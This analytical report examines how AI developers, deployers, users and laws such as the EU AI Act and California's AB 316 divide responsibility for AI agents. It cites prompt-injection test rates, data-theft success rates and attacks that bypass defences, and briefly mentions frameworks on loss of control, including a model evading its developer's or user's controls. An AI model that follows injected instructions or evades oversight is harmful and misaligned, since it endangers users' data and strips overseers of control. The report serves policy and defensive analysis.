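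OpenAI supplements its usual training and monitoring against prompt injection by blocking certain websites. At launch, it also restricted the agent's network access and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not use the agent to steal what was stored there. Automated and human reviewers look for users who abuse the product.

| What OpenAI tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent asks before an action that needs confirmation | 91.0% |
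| Agent asks before a financial transaction or a change to permissions | 100% |
| Agent asks before a high-stakes message | 99.9% |
| Model ignores irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% |
| Model resists theft of data already in the conversation | 78% |
| Model resists theft of data that it would first have to fetch | 67% |

According to OpenAI, the true rate in the first row is higher, because the test wrongly counted some confirmations as missing. The last three rows measure the model without the monitors and confirmations around it.

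The agent therefore asked very reliably before the most serious actions. But these tests measure whether the agent asks, and an approval step works only if the user also notices what is wrong. If an agent asked 91% of the time and its user caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the user would stop only about 12 of every 100 dangerous actions. This example is only illustrative because the two figures come from different products. In it, a more attentive user would improve safety far more than an agent that always asked.

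Purchases are probably easier to check than commands. A shopper sees few approval requests, and someone who asked for cheesecake ingredients would notice if the agent tried to buy a plane ticket instead. The testers had to spot a dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

OpenAI relies on users more to catch the agent's own mistakes than to stop attacks. It lists training, monitors and network restrictions, as well as the user's checks, as protections against prompt injection, but only confirmations and Watch Mode as protections against the agent's mistakes. OpenAI trains the agent to ask for confirmation and designed Watch Mode to pause it when the user leaves, but neither safeguard works unless the user pays attention. A user can keep the page open without reading it.

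### Do approval steps create a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control, while the system and the company behind it keep their reputations. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

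One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Without denying those errors, Elish argues that the design of the automation had helped put the pilots in a position where errors were likely.

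The pilots had to act within minutes, but the office manager, when asked to approve an action, can leave the request unanswered until she understands it. She also fully controls that one action, because it doesn't happen until she agrees. If the request reads "Cancel Thursday's meeting with your largest client?" and she clicks "yes", it is reasonable to hold her responsible.

Her control is much weaker if the request is the sixtieth of the day and reads "Update calendar entry?" She can still refuse, but only by giving up most of what she bought the assistant for. Anthropic similarly writes in its filing that a person who has to approve every action "might as well do the task directly". If she approves the request and the client leaves, the log will show her name beside the decision, but not how little information the request contained.

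For the office manager to be a crumple zone, people must also blame her. The contracts make that more likely, since both OpenAI and Anthropic make individuals responsible for what the agents they use do. Courts may decide otherwise, as the Air Canada case suggests, but she is more likely to answer to her employer than to a court, and her employer may check only the log.

Users who turn the checks off are harder to classify. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. These users chose an avoidable risk, which makes them less like Elish's pilots. But if the only alternative is hundreds of requests that nobody can review properly, the design has influenced that choice.

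Whether an approval step creates a crumple zone therefore depends largely on how often the deployer makes the agent ask for approval and how clearly the agent describes the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, ask about risky ones and never take certain others. It also suggests checkpoints from which people can undo an agent's work, so they don't have to catch every problem in advance. Anthropic likewise opposes rules requiring humans to approve every action, and wants the focus to be on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence on fatigue supports that position, although people who monitor an agent for hours can get tired too.

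### What deployers can learn from published tests

Deployers, by contrast, have to judge a model that somebody else trained. Most start with what their supplier has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects the public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It uses "developer" for the company behind the product, even if another company trained its model.

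The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about outside testing for 23, and documented outside tests for only three. Four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage in the paper gives the number as two.) All four come from companies that train their own models.

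The gaps in public safety information were largest for business platforms, many of which let customers build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety items they looked for on these platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. The platforms often leave customers to choose guardrails with little evidence of how the agent behaves without them.

Some test results may be unpublished, and a large customer may see more in private. The index also leaves out tests of the underlying model, so a product built on a thoroughly tested model could still score badly. Staufer and colleagues justify this by arguing that an agent's planning, tools and memory affect its safety, so buyers who rely only on documents about the model may overestimate how safe the agent is.

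HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot had an outside firm test the platform's security but published neither the methods nor the results. Customers cannot inspect how the underlying OpenAI model behaves, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every way they will use their agents.

### Whether deployers can run the tests themselves

Better published scores might not be enough. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers told NIST that deployers cannot assume a more capable model is a safer one. They had evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of four qualities:

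- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded requests and failing tools
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how often it breaks set limits and how much harm results

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. Many agents that handled a broken connection well still failed when somebody reworded the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the paper behind the filing by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion in a version that covers 15 models. These results don't show how reliable newer models are.

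Anthropic found that Claude asks questions more often when tasks are harder, but researchers at Princeton University found that most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. An agent may therefore ask many questions on a difficult task and still give no warning before its worst mistake.

They recommend that deployers run each task several times (they ran each five times), reword the instructions, introduce faults and record every time the agent breaks a limit. They also recommend setting a minimum standard that the agent must meet before it handles real work, and repeating the tests regularly, because an update can make a model less reliable.

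A few successful trials are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. It will pass two trials in a row, roughly the check that Shavit suggested for users, 81% of the time, and five in a row 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a deployer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

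Few deployers need that much certainty. The researchers at Princeton University think agents working alone in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, but they accept moderate reliability where a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful with that kind of review. The standard for the scheduling assistant therefore depends partly on how well the office manager checks its work, and the experiments on approval suggest that deployers shouldn't rely too heavily on such checks.

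Realistic tests are also expensive. Anthropic told NIST that each one currently takes custom engineering, so companies rarely run them and cannot easily compare the results. It added that deployers in regulated industries lack standard methods for judging how much prompt injection threatens their use. If regulated companies such as banks struggle with this, a small software firm is unlikely to manage it alone.

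### What deployers know that developers cannot see

Deployers also have an advantage over model developers because they know what their product is for, which systems it connects to and how serious a mistake would be. Anthropic has no reliable way to group a customer's API requests into one session. It often cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders is real or part of a test, or whether a person reviews the work later. With so little information, a developer cannot judge whether an agent suits a particular office.

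Deployers can use their knowledge without understanding the model, mainly by limiting what it can access, and many appear to do so. In its API sample, Anthropic found that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. About 73% of actions seemed to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% seemed impossible to reverse.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Claude made the classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. People were also involved in fewer actions on the most complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot, than on the simplest (67% compared with 87%).

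A deployer's control also depends on what its platform offers. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act on their own but had no documented stop control, and some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. A customer can avoid such products if it checks before buying.

The small firm could remove the assistant's ability to cancel meetings, or delay each cancellation by ten minutes so that somebody can stop it. It can do either without knowing how the developer trained the model. But if customers ask for instant cancellations, the firm needs to know how often the assistant picks the wrong meeting. The developer cannot calculate that error rate for calendars it has never seen. The firm would have to run many trials, then repeat them whenever the model changes.

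## How do laws and government frameworks divide the same duties?

The European Union requires the company that trained the model to explain the model's limits, which could help the small firm plan those trials better. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law amended in July 2026, gives duties to the developer, the small firm and the office that buys the assistant. Singapore has published guidance on agents. New liability rules in California and the EU limit how far a company can pass on responsibility for harm.

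### The EU's "provider" and "deployer"

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) therefore describes "providers" as developers and "deployers" as users.

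| Party in the scheduling example | OpenAI's term | EU term |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Small firm that sells the assistant | System deployer | Provider of an AI system |
| Office that uses it for work | User | Deployer |
| Private person who uses it to plan a party | User | None |

Under EU law, the office manager is not usually a deployer, because she uses the assistant on her employer's authority. The duties of "the deployer" therefore fall on her employer, while the firm that OpenAI calls the deployer has a provider's duties.

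The EU AI Act also covers American developers that place AI systems or models on the EU market. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to such providers wherever they are established.

### What the developer owes the firm that builds on its model

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that plan to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must contain enough information for those firms to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the kinds of input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

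The list doesn't include test results. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents, but only to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The small firm may therefore learn that a model can use a calendar but not how often hidden text in an invitation misleads it.

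Even so, the Act requires some work that the companies' documents leave optional or assign to nobody, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents to the authorities.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Shavit and colleagues asked at what point a user's unintended use of a system makes the user responsible for the result. Article 25 answers this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, credit and education. A customer or another company takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

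- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the office starts using the scheduling assistant to allocate shifts based on each employee's past reliability. Allocating work by individual behaviour is a high-risk use, so the office could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements, which a small office could hardly do without help.

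The original provider normally has to give the office information and technical access. It does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms can leave the office with much more work. If a customer used the assistant to arrange hospital appointments, which is probably not a high-risk use, Article 25 would not determine who was responsible.

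The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. This gives a small firm a legal reason to ask a large developer for details that the developer doesn't promise in its standard contract.

### Who has to make human oversight work

The EU AI Act divides human oversight much as OpenAI's white paper divides approval steps, but it requires more of both parties. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

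Anthropic's usage policy holds the reviewer responsible for a high-risk recommendation, whereas Article 26 of the EU AI Act places the duty on the organisation that chose the reviewer. If an office manager has to review sixty requests a day without time to read them, her employer has probably not given her the support that Article 26 requires.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties fall on business customers, and most are more specific than what OpenAI or Anthropic asks of users in its guidance.

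However, the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Anthropic's policy will therefore require human review of many of the same decisions about a year before EU law does.

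The amendments also weakened a duty that providers and deployers share. Both previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

In one area, the amendments divide duties more clearly than the companies do. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to generate such material, or if the system does so foreseeably and reproducibly and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, and isn't responsible for accidental output or for safeguards the provider should have installed. The rule concerns images, but the same approach would help with agents because it makes the party that can install a safeguard responsible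 for its absence.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. The framework, first published in January, describes a chain of model developers, agentic AI system providers, deploying organisations and end users, with the makers of tools alongside. A version from May separates companies that provide platforms from those that build applications on them.

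"Deployer" has roughly its EU meaning here, because the deploying organisation may buy a finished agent or develop its own. That organisation and the people who oversee the agent "remain accountable" for what the agent does. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from MDDI, the ministry responsible for IMDA, also emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable.

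IMDA suggests how a deploying organisation could divide the work internally:

- **Leaders** decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach.
- **Product teams** design, test and monitor them, and teach users how to use them responsibly.
- **Security staff** set minimum protections and run simulated attacks.
- **Users** attend training, follow the rules and report problems promptly.

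The organisation has to tell users what the agent can do, which of their data it can access and who to contact if it malfunctions. In this respect, IMDA treats users' duties as dependent on what the organisation has provided.

IMDA gives the model developer no comparable list. Instead, it tells the deploying organisation to settle the obligations of the developer and other suppliers by contract, for example on security and performance. In the May version, IMDA adds that outside agents can be hard to observe, so organisations should ask for information about the agents' capabilities and logs of their tool calls. If a supplier doesn't offer enough control, the organisation should find another solution or give the agent less to do.

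That is sensible advice for a bank, but a small office will usually have to accept the developer's terms or use the agent less. IMDA's approach therefore gives the model developer less to do than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own documents, which both make the developer responsible for training models to resist attacks.

IMDA's advice on approval steps is more detailed than most of the companies' guidance. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with approval requests that are short and make the risk clear. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system can refuse it by default. The May version also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, since a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping. Planting a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, would test for rubber-stamping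 more directly.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a deployer can make the user's part easier. When Tencent's coding agent proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and its side effects in plain language. It can also ask for approval again if a suspicious command resembles one the user has already allowed.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a company can no longer defend itself by blaming its chatbot, as Air Canada did. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

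The rule, now in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers the developer, the small firm and the office. As defendants, they can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how far others, including each other, were at fault.

If the scheduling assistant leaked a guest's private messages and the guest sued, the developer could argue that the firm had given the assistant too much access, and the firm could argue that the model had not followed its instructions. Neither could argue that nobody was responsible because the assistant had acted on its own.

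This rule is close to the premise in OpenAI's white paper that at least one human entity should answer for every uncompensated direct harm, but it doesn't go as far. The guest must still prove a case against somebody and could lose against every defendant. The rule also doesn't address the contracts through which a developer may recover its costs from a customer.

### The EU's new product liability rules

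The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It now expressly counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. Older products remain under the previous directive.

Suppose a small firm sells a file-organising agent built on a large developer's model, and the agent deletes a customer's family photographs. The firm is the agent's manufacturer. The developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, because components include intangible items built into or connected to a product. If both are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either.

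Several provisions limit how far the companies can pass the loss on to the customer:

- A contract cannot exclude or limit their liability to the injured person. If Anthropic had sold the agent itself, the cap in its consumer terms would not reduce such a claim.
- An attacker's involvement does not reduce their liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. This matters for prompt injection.
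- A manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from a missing safety update, if this was within its control.

The customer must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if they don't. This could help the customer see past what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The companies can argue that the customer was partly at fault, for instance by approving the deletion. The developer also escapes liability if it proves the defect came from the design of the firm's product.

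However, the directive covers a narrow range of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The office that loses its important client and the building firm that pays a false invoice can't claim under these rules. Contracts and other national law still govern those losses.

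The directive also leaves open who ultimately bears the cost. A firm that compensates a customer can try to recover money from the developer under national law, but its contract with the developer may limit how much. The directive protects small makers of software components from such claims if the manufacturer has agreed to waive them. It has no similar protection for a small manufacturer that builds on a large developer's model.

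### What the responses to NIST said

The United States has no comparable federal law for agents, but in January 2026 NIST asked for advice on securing them. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguished controls in the model, controls in the system around it and human oversight. NIST also asked what documentation model developers should give to the firms that build agents, which Article 53 covers in the EU.

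The abstract of *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. The only tasks it mentions are for government, which respondents wanted to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. It reports no agreement on how companies should divide the work.

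The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose founders include all four companies, comes closer to the question in its filing. It calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in language models and a main cause of "rogue actions" (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Google's risk map assigns rogue actions to model consumers alone, so the Forum's explanation supports giving developers a share of the responsibility. The Forum also warns about unsafe configuration, such as weak identity checks, which a model's safety filters were not designed to handle. Preventing this is mostly the deployer's work. The Forum concludes that both the model and the harness carry risks, but it doesn't divide the remedies between companies.

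Other respondents placed more emphasis on protection outside the model. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of more than 80 filings, reports that several argued an agent needs at least one layer of fixed rules that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Two organisations cited attacks that got past existing defences more than 90% of the time. The company that builds or runs the product would have to add that layer. The App Association, a trade group, warned NIST not to assume that every firm has the resources of the largest cloud companies.

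The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, wanted NIST to create incentives for industry to make AI systems secure from the design stage. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Such records would show, for example, whether an office manager asked an AI assistant to cancel a meeting or only to free up an afternoon.

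### Where the model developer's load differs

The table compares the model developer's duties under these rules with those in the four companies' documents.

| Duty | Model developer's load under the outside rules |
|---|---|
| Informing firms that build on the model | Heavier in the EU, where documentation is compulsory |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Heavier in the EU for the most capable models |
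| Reporting serious incidents | Heavier in the EU for the same models |
| Resisting prompt injection | Lighter in Singapore's framework, which leaves it to contracts; the EU sets no specific level of resistance for general-purpose models |
| Cautious default behaviour | Lighter, since neither the EU's general duties for models nor Singapore's framework has an equivalent to OpenAI's advice |
| Approval steps and shutdown | Similar, because the work falls mainly on whoever builds or uses the product |
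| Compensation | Heavier in the EU for certain harm to individuals; largely unchanged for business losses |

A developer that also sells the finished agent has more duties. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the system, so any high-risk duties for the product would fall on OpenAI. If the small firm builds a high-risk agent on the same model, the firm has those duties, and OpenAI's main obligations are to document the model and agree in writing on the help it will give the firm.

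## Did the developers give themselves the lighter share?

The EU requires developers to document their models for the firms that build on them. In their own guidance and contracts, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic chose for themselves what a developer should do. They could therefore be accused of giving model developers duties that are fewer, weaker or cheaper to carry out than developers' power to prevent harm warrants.

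Readers can use the documents to check whether a company gave itself the lighter share of duties, but not whether it meant to favour itself. A short list of developer duties could be worded the same way whether it came from self-interest, the writers' focus on what they knew best, or the software industry's habit of selling products "as is".

### Counting the duties

The table below shows how many of the ten duties compared earlier, from suitability testing to compensation, each company's documents give to each party. A duty that two parties share counts once for each, even if one party's part is optional.

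| Company | Model developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Microsoft divides the work between itself and its customers, so its documents don't fit these columns. Microsoft has a part in three of the ten duties and the customer in seven.

These totals support the charge, but they depend on how one divides the work into duties. Keeping logs and monitoring count as two duties, while resisting prompt injection counts as one, even though OpenAI's share of it has included thousands of hours of simulated attacks. Most of the ten duties also concern running a product, which is naturally the deployer's work. Splitting "training" into several duties would raise the developers' totals without changing what anyone does.

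How firmly a duty is worded also matters, but verbs are comparable only within one document. The next table scores the seven practices in the 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues. For each practice, every party with a part in it gets a score based on the strongest verb that applies to that party.

| Scoring rule | Model developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for any part | 4 | 6 | 5 |
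| Two points for "should", one for anything weaker | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Five points for "should", one for anything weaker | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Only "should" counts | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Developers score lowest under every scoring rule, but the size of the gap depends on how much weight a "should" gets. All the extra points come from suitability testing, where the white paper requires either the deployer or the user to act, so neither has a firm duty of its own. The choice of verbs therefore adds little support to the charge that developers gave themselves the lighter share.

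OpenAI can answer any such count of duties by pointing out that Shavit and colleagues disclaimed a fixed allocation of responsibility. That disclaimer is a good reason not to treat the white paper as OpenAI's final view of who owes what, but it is a weaker defence of the paper's likely effect, because courts, regulators and firms that build on the list as intended will also repeat its gaps.

### What the documents leave out

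The white paper's largest gap is training, which Shavit and colleagues set aside because nobody could guarantee how a trained model would behave.

This argument rules out a duty to achieve a result, but it allows a duty to take certain steps. A doctor can't promise a cure but still has to examine the patient. Similarly, a developer that can't predict its model's behaviour could still train the model to ask before spending money, measure how often it does so, and tell deployers if an update makes it ask less often.

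In one of their open questions, Shavit and colleagues asked which tests the developer should be expected to do instead of the deployer. They gave the example of "universally useful checks", such as whether a system tends to act in line with its user's goals. A developer could do these checks once for everybody, but they left open whether it should, while telling the deployer or user to test for suitability.

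OpenAI has since begun training models against prompt injection, though it can't guarantee the result, so the uncertainty didn't rule out writing a training practice.

*No One to Blame* (2026) sorts failures of accountability for AI into nine categories. One is shifting accountability onto the AI system or its end users. Another is presenting AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond meaningful human control. The white paper's case for leaving out training somewhat resembles the latter, but that doesn't make it wrong, because Shavit and colleagues were describing a real limit of the science.

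The other gaps are narrower. Google's risk map omits training as a control for accidental rogue actions, and Microsoft's scheme omits the outside company that trained the model.

Anthropic assigns duties to developers in its NIST filing, but one sentence is lopsided. In it, Anthropic writes that model developers "have work to do on robustness" and then lists five established practices for deployers. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic asks developers for specific behaviours but gives no measure of when they have done enough.

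### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. William Landes and Richard Posner analysed accident law in similar economic terms in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*. Shavit and colleagues cite that book when they say accountability should reduce harm as efficiently as possible, but they don't work out which party could carry out each practice most cheaply.

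The principle began as a rule about liability, but it can also help decide who should take on preventive duties. That often depends on how many deployers one fix can serve.

Suppose a scheduling assistant sometimes cancels the wrong meeting, which costs each deployer's customers $5,000 a year. (All figures here are invented.) The developer could spend $1 million a year training its model to check which meeting the user means, which would prevent 60% of the losses. Or each deployer could spend $2,000 a year on a good approval step, which would prevent 90%.

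| | 10 deployers | 5,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly losses with no precaution | $50,000 | $25 million |
| Training: cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Training: losses prevented | $30,000 | $15 million |
| Approval steps: total cost | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Approval steps: losses prevented | $45,000 | $22.5 million |
| **Better choice** | Approval steps, by $995,000 | Training, by $1.5 million |

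With 10 deployers, the training costs far more than it saves. With 2,000, the two options are equally good. With 5,000, training is better even though it prevents a smaller share of the losses, because the developer pays for it only once.

An approval step isn't always worth adding once the developer has trained the model. An average deployer's customers then lose only $2,000 a year, and the step would cost $2,000 to save $1,800 of that. But if a deployer's customers originally stood to lose $20,000, the step would still save $7,200. The developer should therefore make the general fix, and deployers with more at stake should add their own.

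Large developers are probably closer to the second column. Cobbe and colleagues point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that a few companies, notably the major cloud providers, supply services to millions of customers. A fault in a widely used model can likewise reach every product built on it.

Developers can answer that deployers know what an agent is for and control what it can access. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this view further than the four companies do. It treats the language model as a service that recommends actions, and the agent as the software that accepts those recommendations and activates tools. It therefore assigns the agent, as a stand-in for its designer, the main responsibility for protecting the user and repairing harm to third parties. It assigns the user the final responsibility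 for choosing to use the whole chain.

This argument is right about permissions, which depend on facts about the office that a developer can't know. It is much less convincing for faults that every deployer inherits, such as a model's tendency to guess when it should ask, because a deployer can refuse a bad recommendation only if it can recognise one.

Deployers may also lack the information they need to manage the risks they are responsible for, as in the false invoice case. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* still recommends that a regulated firm that uses AI remain primarily responsible, and that regulators give more attention to the companies that shaped the risk.

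*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Those studies also find that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as developers come to know more than operators do. The paper is about catastrophes, however, so its conclusion may not hold for everyday harm. For example, a deployer that can cap an agent's payments at $500 has a cheap and effective precaution however autonomous the model is.

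Making only the party that can prevent a harm most easily responsible for it can also go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't bear some of the loss will tend to do too little to prevent it. The paper says current rules expose the person who approves an agent's last step to the loss, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error.

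*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes joint liability for developers and deployers of AI that companies keep updating while people use it. Both would be responsible, for example, for designing systems that reduce the risk from attacks. For open-source models, the paper would instead hold the deployer that adapted the model liable first.

By this standard, several of the companies' assignments are sound. Microsoft is right to leave file permissions to its customers, and Google is right to make deployers limit an agent's tools. OpenAI's white paper gave default behaviour mainly to the developer, which can fix it for everyone, but it used the word "could", which falls short of a requirement. Google's choice to leave accidental rogue actions to deployers alone is harder to justify.

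### Advice compared with contracts

The case that developers gave themselves the lighter share is strongest when one compares the companies' recommendations with the terms they make customers sign. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted their clauses by how they treated ownership, responsibility, data and delegation.

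All nine providers gave users rights over the output and made them responsible for how they use it. A programmer may use or sell the code a tool writes but must make sure it is correct and lawful. GitHub's terms, for instance, make the user fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. The providers differed more on how far users must cover the company's legal costs and on what the company may do with users' data.

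Treude argues that the contracts treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended. This reduces "delegation" to "use", so the user is responsible for the result however much the agent did alone. That makes sense if a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but less so if an agent changes dozens of files while the programmer is away. Treude also found that the duty to check output rarely appears in the product itself, so some users may see it only when they create an account.

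These findings are preliminary and cover only coding tools, and one of the documents dates from 2023. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which covers some of the same documents, likewise describes the arrangement as coherent for closely supervised tools but strained for agents that make larger changes. It also cites Hydari and Muzaffar, who argue that whether accountability can move with the work depends partly on how much effort it takes to check that work. If checking an agent's changes takes as long as making them, a contract can assign responsibility to users without giving them a practical way to exercise it.

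OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts turn the advice that users review an agent's actions into an obligation. But they don't give customers an enforceable promise about the developer's training, such as a minimum rate of resistance to prompt injection.

The companies have a reasonable defence of their liability caps. A developer that charges a small firm $500 a month can't insure every deal that the firm's customers might lose, and without a cap it might refuse to serve small firms. But this doesn't explain why the developer should promise no particular precautions. Disclaimers are also common in software, which explains why the companies use them but doesn't show that they suit agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this can make risk management less effective when those users lack practical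 control.

### Duties that developers set for themselves

Developers can also reply that counting the duties in their agent guidance leaves out their heaviest ones, which they describe elsewhere. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets out how the company itself will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will apply.

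OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, the same month as its white paper on agents. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a system that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

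Agents are mainly a peripheral topic. The 2025 version lists long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among its research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Of the three main areas, cybersecurity covers an agent that can break into computers, but none covers an agent that buys the wrong plane ticket.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further on agents. It covers "loss of control", which includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. But the framework is about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The $4,000 payment to a fraudster in the invoice example is far smaller. OpenAI also calls most of its risk levels for loss of control "exploratory". And because OpenAI wrote the framework partly to meet rules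 in California and the EU, it is weaker evidence of what the company would do voluntarily.

Critics questioned how firm OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer than the old and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

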